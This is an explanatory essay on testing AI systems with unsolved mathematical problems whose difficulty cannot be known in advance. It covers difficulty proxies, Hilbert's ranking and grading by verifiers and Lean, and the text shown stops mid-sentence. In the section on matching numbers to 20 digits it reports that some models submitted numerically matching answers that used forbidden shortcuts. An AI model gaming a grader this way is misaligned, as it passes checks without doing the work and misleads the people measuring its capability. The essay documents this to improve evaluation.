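# Evaluating AI systems on problems whose difficulty cannot be known in advance

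## Why can the difficulty of some problems not be known in advance?

Researchers measure what an AI system can do mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, called items, with correct answers, called the ground truth, and a rule for scoring the system's responses, usually by the percentage it gets right. Like a school exam, a benchmark depends on somebody having already answered the questions. But nobody has yet done some of the work people now most want to test, such as proving new theorems, discovering new facts, and replacing ideas that a whole field takes for granted. Governments and forecasters care about such work partly because an AI system that can do new research might also do dangerous research.

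Some tests of AI systems have to use open problems, which are questions with no publicly known solution at a stated date. A problem's difficulty is the effort a specified kind of solver needs to solve it, and nobody has measured that effort for an open problem.

### What an ordinary benchmark takes for granted

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) described a typical hard benchmark of its day. More than 60 mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large whole number or a matrix, which a program can check and which a guesser has less than a 1% chance of getting right. Specialists typically need hours or days per problem. Reviewers checked both the answers and the difficulty ratings, but a second review of a random sample still found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.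 None of the six leading models tested in 2024 solved more than 2% of the problems. This result was meaningful because the answers were known, as was roughly how long specialists need to find them.

Testers have four usual ways to put a number on an item's difficulty. They can take the share of some group of people who solve it, so that an item 80% get right is easier for that group than one 15% get right. They can time experts. They can ask the item's author for a rating. Or they can work backwards from the pattern of who solves what, a method known as item response theory. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each solver an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale, and sets the chance of success at

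P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A solver whose ability (θ) equals an item's difficulty (b) succeeds half the time. A statistician estimates θ and b by looking for the values that make the recorded successes and failures most probable.

If nobody has solved a problem, the share of solvers is zero whether the problem would take a month's work or will remain unsolved for a century. The time experts have spent on it so far gives only a minimum for how long a solution takes. In the Rasch model, when every recorded attempt has failed, raising the difficulty parameter b always makes the record more probable, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite.

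The author's rating is the one difficulty estimate that testers can still collect for an unsolved problem, but it is a forecast, because the proposer, unlike an exam writer, has no known solution to base it on. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a later benchmark made up entirely of unsolved problems, contributors guessed how long the best-suited mathematician, working full time, would need for an even chance of success. The guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and the mathematicians generally stressed that they were "quite possibly, no better than noise". Epoch AI thinks the wide range still carries a little information. Testers can also use indirect measures of difficulty, such as the number of people who have seriously tried to solve a problem.

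A problem stops being a fair test at about the time someone could first measure its difficulty, which is when it is solved. After that, the test may be contaminated, meaning that a solution, or a strong hint of one, reaches the model before or during the test. A solution published before the model's training cutoff, the date after which its developers included nothing in its training data, may be in that data, and one published later may still reach the model through a web search. Epoch AI therefore removes a problem from its set as soon as anyone solves it.

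### Hard for people, hard for a machine, and worth doing

How hard a problem is for people, how hard it is for a given AI system and how much its solution matters are separate quantities, though it is easy to infer one from another when a problem is famous. For example, multiplying two 50-digit numbers is slow and error-prone for a person working by hand but trivial for a computer, and the answer usually doesn't matter to anyone.

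Epoch AI's contributors rate each problem's importance separately from their estimate of how long a human would take to solve it. They place the problem in one of four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", based on what mathematicians would gain from a solution. An expert can judge this without knowing how the solution goes.

A problem's difficulty for an AI system depends on both the system and the conditions, including the budget, which is the money, computation and time allowed for one attempt. Two releases from autumn 2026, both described as problems solved with AI, show how much budgets can differ. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. Alpöge described finding it "working with Claude", Anthropic's model, as Yates (2026)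 reported in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. A month earlier, the company OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results. Citing *Quanta Magazine*, Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge's proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work, while most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt.

A failure can also mislead us about a problem's difficulty. When Epoch AI gave its first open problems to two leading models through their ordinary web apps, the models sometimes recognized a problem as open and gave up. Such failures give little evidence of how hard the problem would have been for a model that kept going.

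Some people also suspect that AI systems have been solving famous problems that happen to suit them. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about advanced AI, who argued that the Riemann hypothesis ends this suspicion. People had named it for decades as the problem to watch, so nobody can have picked it out afterwards because a machine had solved it. This is a good answer to the charge of selection, but it leaves open whether the problem was easier for a machine than for people. Torres also relays the view of the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who observed that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people could readily recall all of that, whereas a language model may have met much of it in training. Part of what made the problem hard for people may therefore have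 been little obstacle for Claude, though no one has tested this.

### When the question itself is missing

A well-posed open problem has a fixed target, but the effort needed to solve it is unknown. For example, one problem in Epoch AI's set is to find a polynomial of degree 23, with whole-number coefficients, whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries called M23. Nobody had found one when the set came out, but a computer can quickly check any candidate.

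Even when a problem looks fixed, what counts as solving it can change. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert presented a list of 23 problems that shaped much of the following century's mathematics. The first, the continuum hypothesis, concerns the sizes of infinite sets. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hilbert problems*, Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen settled it in an unexpected sense, by showing that it can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of set theory. Anyone rating its difficulty in 1900 would have rated how hard it was to find a proof or disproof, which those axioms cannot provide. Hilbert's statement of the twelfth problem contained mistakes that probably slowed progress, as the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) recounts, but work on the problem still led to a new branch of number theory.

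Other discoveries begin without a statement. The researcher has to find the question, and nobody can rate its difficulty before it has been asked. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 paper was about how many primes lie below a given number, and he arrived at his hypothesis while working on that. Within a week of the 2026 proof, a colleague told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI lacks real creativity because no AI has come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. That seems a fair reply to someone who had said that machines would never prove such a thing. But finding a question and answering one are different abilities, and a test that supplies the statement doesn't measure whether the system could have found it.

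Work that changes a field's basic concepts is even harder to place on a difficulty scale, because it can change what counts as a solution. Hilbert made his name in 1888 by proving that certain algebraic objects exist, without constructing them or suggesting how to. *Hilbert's Eighth Problem* (Derbyshire, 2003) quotes the response of Paul Gordan, after whom the problem Hilbert had solved was named: "This is not mathematics. This is theology." Most mathematicians accepted the proof, and such arguments are now routine, but a grader who shared Gordan's standards would have marked the proof wrong.

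Testers also cannot sort problems in advance by whether they need new concepts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), written in July, before the Riemann proof, judged that the best AI results until then had applied known techniques. It added that nobody can tell beforehand which of its open problems, if any, need new theory. That becomes clear only when people study the solutions.

### What logic rules out

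No program can determine, for every statement, how hard it is to prove.

Fix a formal system: a consistent set of axioms and rules, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, in which a computer can check whether a given text is a valid proof. Call a function computable if some program can work out its value for every input. Now suppose somebody had a computable function f such that every provable statement n symbols long has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A program could then decide whether any statement at all is provable:

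1. Count the statement's symbols, n, and compute f(n).
2. List every text of up to f(n) symbols. There are finitely many.
3. Check each one to see whether it is a valid proof of the statement.
4. If one of them is, the statement is provable. If none is, no proof exists.

The program would be extremely slow, but it would always finish with the right answer. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can do this, so f cannot exist. However fast a computable function grows, the shortest proofs of some provable statements are longer than the limit it sets.

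The result applies to difficulty as well as length. Writing a proof takes at least one step per symbol, so a guaranteed upper bound on a solver's effort is also an upper bound on the proof's length. If a program could compute such a bound for every provable statement, taking the largest bound among all statements of each length would give the function f that cannot exist.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how much longer a proof can be than the statement it proves. The hypothesis fits on one line and says that every "non-trivial" zero of a certain function has real part ½. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs in which a computer checks every step, and Torres reports that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. A much shorter proof may exist, but being short would not make it easy to find. A proof of 1,000 symbols, for example,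 would be one of about 10^1699 possible texts of that length in a 50-symbol alphabet.

Estimates for particular problems can still be useful. The theorem concerns a single procedure with a guarantee for every statement, and most practical questions require much less. Similarly, Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a general method of deciding whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists, but people still routinely settle individual equations of this kind. For example, 6x + 9y = 20 has no whole-number solution, because 3 divides the left side but not 20. Some whole classes of statements also have a known upper limit on the work needed. Checking a formula of propositional logic with n true-or-false variables takes at most 2^n rows of a truth table.

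An estimate of a problem's difficulty can be good without being guaranteed. A mathematician who knows which tools exist and where earlier attempts failed has information that the problem statement alone doesn't contain. The value of that information can be judged only by how accurate past estimates were, and the most famous case is not encouraging.

### Hilbert's ranking

Around 1919, Hilbert gave a lecture on number theory at Göttingen and picked out three problems that are easy to state and very hard to solve. One was the Riemann hypothesis. Another was Fermat's last theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The third was to show that 2 to the power √2, about 2.665, is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Constance Reid tells the story in her biography *Hilbert* (1970).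 Carl Ludwig Siegel, then a student in the audience, recalled how Hilbert ranked the problems, but the exact wording is uncertain because it comes from memory.

| Problem | Hilbert's reported expectation | Proved | Years after 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Hilbert hoped to live to see it | 2026 | 107 |
| Fermat's last theorem | The youngest listeners might see it | 1995 | 76 |
| Transcendence of 2 to the power √2 | Nobody in the hall would see it | 1930 | 11 |

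The problems were solved in exactly the reverse of the expected order. Thirteen years before Hilbert died, Rodion Kuzmin proved the result that was supposed to be the most remote. In 1934 Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently proved the general theorem behind it, which was the seventh problem on Hilbert's list. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem followed in 1995, according to Scientific American, and Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November 2026. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

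Hilbert's reasons were sensible. The Riemann hypothesis looked close to being solved because people had been making progress near it. Two mathematicians had proved the prime number theorem, the main result in the area, in 1896, and Derbyshire dates one of the first major advances on the hypothesis itself to 1914. Hilbert was more pessimistic about Fermat's Last Theorem. When asked why he had never tried it, he said that he would need three years of intensive study just to begin, and would probably fail. No one could see a method for the problem of 2 to the power √2.

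The standard way to prove that a number is transcendental is to assume that it is not, build an "auxiliary function" that equals zero at a great many points, and deduce that some non-zero whole number must be smaller than 1, which is absurd. The hard part is building the function. In 1932 Siegel used a counting argument to show that a suitable function exists without writing it down. *Auxiliary functions in transcendence proofs* (2009) calls this idea crucial to the subject's development, and according to *An introduction to the strategy of transcendence proofs* (2026), it opened the way to Schneider's solution of the seventh problem. Siegel's argument was an existence proof, of the kind that Gordan had called theology. In 1919 Hilbert had correctly judged how far the problem was beyond the methods of the time, but he had no way to know what methods would exist by 1932.

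The dates of solution don't establish that the true order of difficulty is the reverse of Hilbert's, because they also depend on how many people were trying. In May 2026, *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) described the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that hardly anyone was working on. For many of the 167 years it was open, it received little effort. The dates also depend on the tools available. Kuzmin and Wiles worked without AI, but Alpöge, the last solver in the table, worked with it, and Hilbert was not ranking the problems for solvers who had AI. Later forecasters could take AI into account and were still wrong, this time because they were too cautious. According to Yudkowsky, one week before Alpöge's announcement they expected the proof in 2035.

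## What can stand in for a difficulty rating?

People who choose or compare open problems estimate their difficulty from how long a problem has been open, how many people have tried it, how much they have written about it, what prize it carries and what experts think of it. These all have some connection with difficulty, but each also depends on other things, such as fashion or one person's taste. In 2026 AI systems solved enough open problems to allow a rough test of most of these substitutes.

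### Years and attempts

The length of time a problem has been open is some evidence of its difficulty, because easy problems tend to be solved early. Suppose that half of all new problems are easy, with a 10% chance of being solved in any year when mathematicians work on them, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. After 50 years of work, about 0.5% of the easy problems (0.9^50) and 61% of the hard ones (0.99^50) are still open, so about 99% of the remaining problems are hard.

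That calculation counts years of work, though, so a problem's age is informative only if people kept trying to solve it. If mathematicians worked on a problem in just two of the 50 years, the chance that it is hard rises only from 50% to 55%.

Even a problem believed to be open may already have been solved. Many of the problems that AI systems have solved come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has been collecting them on a website since 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated solution to Erdős problem 333 on the site on Christmas morning 2025. Barreto believed that no human had solved it, but a few hours later another user pointed out that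 Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site marked as open. The team solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more.

Counting serious attempts comes closer to measuring difficulty, but the count is always incomplete because mathematicians seldom publish their failures. It also misleads when people have been trying to prove something false. Mathematicians generally believed Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample. Every attempt to prove the conjecture was bound to fail, so those failures are weak evidence of how hard the counterexample was to find. Counterexamples are common enough for this to matter. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser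 and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 open problems in OpenAI's October release, and 78 of the results were counterexamples, though not all of these will have overturned a common belief.

### Papers and prizes

Counts of the papers about a problem and the citations to them show how much attention it has had, which helps distinguish a problem that has resisted effort from a neglected one. But papers can also make a problem easier by giving later solvers partial results to build on, and even a heavily studied problem may have a simple solution that everyone has missed.

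The number of papers about a problem can be a poor guide to whether it has a short proof. For example, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, proposed in 1962, states how many connections a network needs before it must contain every tree (a connected network without loops) of a given size. Mathematicians had proved many special cases before OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved it in full in 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, calls the argument "surprisingly short and elegant".

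Erdős offered prizes from his own money, ranging from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the amount reflected how important he thought a problem was, how difficult, or both, so a large prize may mean only that he thought the problem was important. The amount also reflects just one person's opinion at the time he made the offer.

The best-known mathematical prizes do not rank problems by difficulty, because they are all worth the same amount. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven "Millennium" problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. According to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, one was solved before 2026, and two of the remaining six were solved that year with the help of AI. Money and fame attract solvers, so a prized problem may well be solved sooner than an obscure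 one that is just as hard.

### Ratings of importance

Experts can also rate problems directly, though what they find easiest to rate is importance. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has an editorial board of three mathematicians, Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, who review proposed problems for what Epoch AI calls notability. It has four tiers:

| Tier | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Someone posed the problem at least 10 years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It bears on wider questions, but no major research program treats it as a priority. |
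| Solid result | Solving problems like this one would count as good typical work for a strong specialist. People outside the subfield would probably take little interest. |
| Major advance | The median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and would probably make time to understand the outline of the solution. |
| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any area would want to know about the result. It would be a candidate for one of the year's best in all of mathematics. |

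When a problem could fit more than one tier, Epoch AI chooses the lower, because it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after someone had solved it. The top three tiers depend on how mathematicians would react to a solution, and their criteria don't include how hard it would be to find, so a "breakthrough" problem could turn out to be easier than a "solid result". The lowest tier does set a minimum for age and effort, but only as an entry standard.

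Mathematicians know from their own work that an important result can be easy to prove. The mathematician David Bessis had an idea for a theorem on the morning of a conference talk. The proof felt so obvious, and the result so compelling, that he added it to his last slide as an informal remark. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he calls it the best theorem of his career.

A result's importance to mathematicians is also different from its practical value. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's October results. But he thought that people who dismissed the results for this reason misunderstood mathematical progress.

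Importance may still be an indirect sign of difficulty. Mathematicians try harder to solve problems they care about, so more people have probably tried and failed to solve an important open problem than a minor one. Epoch AI similarly relies on past effort for problems that require improving an existing record. It marks such a problem as solved once somebody breaks the record. The new record could serve as the next target, but hardly anyone would have tried to beat it, so beating it would be harder to interpret.

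### Bloom's objection

Bloom criticized the use of his website of Erdős problems to measure AI progress. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, importance and how much effort people had put into them. Many of those that AI solved were obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. A count of solved Erdős problems therefore gives the same weight to a famous conjecture as to a question that hardly anyone had tried.

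Bloom makes an exception for three of the AI solutions, those to the unit distance conjecture and to problems 146 and 183. These problems were famous in their fields, and mathematicians had written many papers about each.

Bloom answered his own objection by choosing better problems in advance. With Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, he went through the 652 problems still open in August 2026 and picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting to form a benchmark of 68 conjectures. He required that a proof or disproof of each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it, and would interest many people in the field. Most had received much attention in recent decades. Bloom set no upper limit on apparent difficulty. He avoided problems whose solution would immediately settle another on the list. Where Erdős had left a question vague, he chose the version closest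 to its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe the selection as "very personal and subjective". For example, seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Another mathematician would have made a different list, but Bloom chose the problems before the test, so he could not have based his choice on which ones the AI systems solved.

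The selection does well at screening out neglected and unimportant problems, but it can't guarantee difficulty. Bloom warned that some of the problems might have surprisingly simple solutions, and some soon turned out to. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures within the test's fixed budget and three more in extra attempts. The five include the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which has a short proof, and two others for which the model found elementary arguments. For problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, it found three different proofs, all elementary and reasonably short.

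### Did old and famous problems hold out longer in 2026?

AI systems, or people working with them, solved problems of very different ages within a few months of each other. The dates below come from Quanta Magazine, nofilk's *AI is Rewriting Mathematics*, and Herbst's *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026).

| Problem | Open since | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May |
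| Graffiti conjectures 39 and 40 | about 1986 | July |
| Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture | about 1996 | July |
| Brandt's regular supergraph problem | about 2006 | July |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | late 1960s | November |
| VP versus VNP | late 1970s | November |

Age doesn't predict the order in which the problems were settled. An 80-year-old conjecture was settled two months before one that was about 20 years old. The famous problems didn't all come last either. Fortune (2026) reported that the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, was also settled in July. Some of the younger problems took little ingenuity from the people involved. According to nofilk, the mathematician Dmitry Rybin disproved the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture about graphs by asking ChatGPT for a counterexample and insisting that it keep looking.

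A list of solved problems is a biased sample, however. Companies prefer to announce results on old problems, because age impresses people. Each problem in OpenAI's August announcement had been open for at least ten years, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*. To find out whether older problems take longer to solve, a researcher would need to follow a fixed list, including the problems that stay unsolved, and record how much effort people and machines put into each one.

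OpenAI's October release allows a rough version of this test for importance, because OpenAI disclosed about how many problems it had tried. The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. Leech and colleagues found that the 372 included 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). Language models compare problems in pairs, and a statistical model combines their judgments into the ranking. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is neither an expert consensus nor a forecast of which problems will be solved next.

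If OpenAI tried all 500 of the top problems, its model got results on 18% of them. The other 282 results would come from about 3,500 problems, a rate of 8%. If OpenAI tried fewer of the top problems, the gap is wider. So the problems that language models ranked as most important yielded results at least twice as often as the rest.

AI did not do worse on important problems in October, but this doesn't show that important problems are easier. About a quarter of the 372 results settle only special cases, and one result may count towards several ranked problems. OpenAI may also have spent more on famous problems, as it apparently did on a major partial result about the Riemann hypothesis. Important problems tend to have clear statements and a large literature, and both may help a language model.

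Fame looks more informative if we measure a problem's resistance by effort instead of time. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October results each took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took months of expert-guided work. Among the Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra solved, age and cost are faintly linked. Problem 1, from 1931, cost at least $405 per solution. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, cost $363, and problem 74, which appears in a 1982 paper, cost as little as $47. Three problems are far too few to establish a pattern, and problem 571, whose proof Bloom considers the most difficult of the five, cost more than the cheapest solution to problem 1.

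For a while, the branch of mathematics seemed to be a better predictor than any of these. Quanta Magazine explained in August that language models were solving Erdős problems mainly because most of them belong to number theory, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and graph theory, where the models do better than in other branches. The problems' wide range of difficulty also helped, because the models' abilities were just as uneven. Two months later, OpenAI's release covered most broad areas of mathematics, so the branch may already be a much less useful predictor.

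### Forecasts by experts

Experts can base a forecast on everything above and on their knowledge of which methods exist. The forecast can still be wrong if they start by assuming the wrong answer to the problem.

The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) takes about n³ operations. Since the late 1960s, researchers have looked for the smallest exponent that could replace the 3. They brought it down to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2. It can't be lower than 2, because just writing down the answer takes n² steps. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released a proof in November 2026 that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. An expert who had estimated how long it would take to reach 2 would have been estimating the time needed for an impossible result.

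Experts also disagree widely about problems that are still open. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts think the answer is no, written P ≠ NP. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a related algebraic statement, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had treated as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Herbst reports that OpenAI released its own proof hours later. In a blog post about that week's results, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

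Aaronson extrapolates from the pace of recent results, and Fortnow bases his judgment on seeing no route to a solution. Both kinds of reasoning misled Hilbert in 1919.

Partial progress was a better guide in 2026. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had greatly improved on decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis. In October, OpenAI's model proved that none of the zeros the hypothesis concerns has a real part above 7/8. Until then, mathematicians had excluded only a narrow, shrinking part of the region where a zero might lie. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called this a result "that no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". The full proof of the hypothesis came six weeks later, years before forecasters expected it.

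Forecasts about the whole field have varied just as much. In an interview excerpted in Math Scholar's *New AI stuns mathematicians with its problem-solving skill* (2025), the mathematician Terence Tao heard that AI researchers Tony Wu and Christian Szegedy expected machines to be better than any human at finding proofs within two to three years. Tao himself predicted that AI would become useful to mathematicians in three years, as a "co-pilot". By December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) was describing the leading systems as "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". The post dates this change to the previous few months, when AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. In mid-2025, the headline achievement had still been a gold medal in a competition for high-school students. Wu and Szegedy's forecast was much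 closer than Tao's, at least about finding proofs.

### How long a failure stays informative

The most useful substitute is a record of serious failed attempts that states who or what made them and with what budget. AI testers can keep much more complete records of this kind than mathematicians do. GPT-6 Astra, for example, completed 172 attempts on 56 of Bloom's conjectures, at least two on each, and solved none of them. Another attempt on one of these conjectures by the same model at a similar cost would probably fail too.

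Such a record can lose its value as soon as the solver changes. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, but four other models each tried it once, with a budget of $300, and failed. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported that in August 2026 OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems "without success", apparently including Millennium problems. By the end of November, AI had helped to solve two of those.

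Decades of well-documented human effort are good evidence that people using the same methods won't solve a problem soon, but much weaker evidence about whether the next AI model will. Once the effort is known, a problem's age adds little, and papers are useful mainly as evidence of effort. Prizes and notability tiers are better guides to a problem's importance than to its difficulty. Experts may be able to tell a month's work from a decade's, but the record gives little reason to trust them to make finer distinctions.

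A problem's age may also become less informative. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. If others do the same, a problem may stay open for years only because people have left it to AI.

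## How can an answer be graded when nobody knows it?

On an ordinary benchmark, a grader compares each response with the correct answer. An open problem has no public correct answer, so testers need another way to grade responses. They can have a program check an object the AI system produced, have a computer check a formal proof, ask experts to read a written proof, use AI models to screen answers before people look at them, or measure a result in a laboratory. Any of these methods can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. They must also withstand AI systems that try to pass without solving the problem.

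### Objects that are hard to find and easy to check

Solving some problems means finding an object, such as a graph, a polynomial or a list of numbers, that has certain properties. Finding the object may take years, but a program called a verifier can check it in seconds. Researchers call this difference the generator–verifier gap. The verifier doesn't need a known solution to check an answer.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of problems whose answers a program can check. It has 113 problems, up from 101 in an earlier version, and all but ten are unsolved. One of them asks for seven rows of six whole numbers. Each row starts at 0 and increases, and no difference between two numbers in the same row may occur twice anywhere in the seven rows. The best published arrangement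 has 112 as its largest number, so a solution must stay at 111 or below. The verifier computes all 105 differences, 15 from each row, then looks for repeats and checks the largest number.

Because such a verifier accepts only arrangements, it can't accept a proof that no better arrangement exists. A smaller version of the problem, with two rows of three numbers, has such a proof. The rows 0, 1, 7 and 0, 2, 5 have differences 1, 6, 7 and 2, 3, 5, with no repeats, and their largest number is 7. To get the largest number down to 6, the six differences would have to be the numbers 1 to 6, which add up to 21. But in each row the largest difference is the sum of the other two, so the total must be even. No arrangement can therefore reach 6, so 7 is the smallest possible.

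This kind of checking can confirm that an object works, but not that no such object exists. That limitation affects Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, in which every problem has its own verifier. Epoch AI guesses that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, because the object doesn't exist or is too large to check. The estimate combines very rough guesses about each problem. Epoch AI left out problems where mathematicians agree that no solution exists, but kept some where they disagree. One of these amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture, an open question about four-dimensional shapes.

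Adamczewski and Bloom count 50 problems in the set. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, a system that solved everything solvable would still fail on 5 to 20 of them. If someone proves by ordinary means that an object doesn't exist, Epoch AI will remove the problem unless the proof is mainly AI-generated, in which case it will credit AI with the solution.

The verifiers can also be wrong. Some only substitute numbers into an equation, but others run specialized mathematical software. Epoch AI reviews the code and tests each verifier on variants of the problem with known solutions. Even so, it removed two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity" (quoted in Adamczewski and Bloom).

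Other verifiers may accept incorrect solutions, because Epoch AI allows strong numerical evidence in place of proof. For example, mathematicians believe that nobody can factor certain very large numbers quickly without a general breakthrough. A program that factors a few of them in the time allowed almost certainly uses a new method, but this doesn't prove that the method always works. Epoch AI therefore waits for a mathematician to confirm a solution before adding it to its main chart.

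The method also restricts which mathematics gets tested. Epoch AI acknowledges that its problems lean towards combinatorics and number theory, and that AI may be especially good at problems with checkable answers.

### Matching a number to 20 digits

HorizonMath also asks for exact formulas for numbers that mathematicians can so far only compute approximately. Grading takes four steps:

1. The testers compute the number to many digits, usually by numerical integration or by adding up a series.
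2. The AI system sees the problem and the first few digits, and returns a formula as a short computer program.
3. A language model inspects the program for forbidden shortcuts.
4. If it finds none, the grading software evaluates the formula and compares the result with the testers' number to 20 digits, or fewer if the testers trust fewer.

One problem concerns an integral from a calculation in mathematical physics, with a value of about 1.77425. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proposed the formula

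Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials beyond the whole numbers. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits. Wang and colleagues also give a derivation, so in this case the evidence goes beyond numerical agreement.

The large number of digits makes a coincidental match unlikely. Suppose a system tries a billion wrong formulas whose values are spread evenly between 1 and 2. About 10,000 of them would match a given number in that range to five decimal places, but the chance that even one would match to 20 places is about 1 in 100 billion.

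But some near misses have a mathematical cause, which chance calculations don't account for. The number e^(π√163) differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, so the two are identical when rounded to 20 significant digits. Wang and colleagues therefore call an accepted formula a strong conjecture until someone proves it.

Shortcuts are a more common problem than coincidences. A program that computes the integral numerically will match every digit without discovering anything. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding tool Codex, gave 50 answers that matched numerically but broke the rules, and GPT-5.4 Pro gave 43. The best system had only 13 accepted answers, so grading on numerical matches alone would have made the models look far more capable than they were.

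The language model that screens for shortcuts can miss a subtle one or reject an unusual but legitimate formula. Screening is difficult partly because mathematicians have no agreed definition of an exact formula, or "closed form". HorizonMath allows any finite expression built from a long list of standard functions, but another benchmark could reasonably choose a different definition.

### Proofs that a computer checks

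Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to check. If the proof is in Lean, however, a computer can check it. FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 conjectures that Bloom selected, works like this:

1. The testers fix a statement of each conjecture in Lean. They took 50 from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each translation.
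2. The AI system writes a Lean proof of the statement or of its negation.
3. A program called Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly the fixed statement, with the same definitions, and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
4. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks individual steps, goes through the whole proof again from scratch.

Adamczewski and Bloom say that accepting a proof still requires trusting the kernel, Comparator and the sealed-off environment in which Comparator runs. The fixed statement also has to mean what mathematicians think it means, and no proof checker can establish that.

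The Erdős–Straus conjecture, one of the 68, shows how a translation could go wrong. It says that for every whole number n above 2 there are three different positive whole numbers x, y and z such that

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

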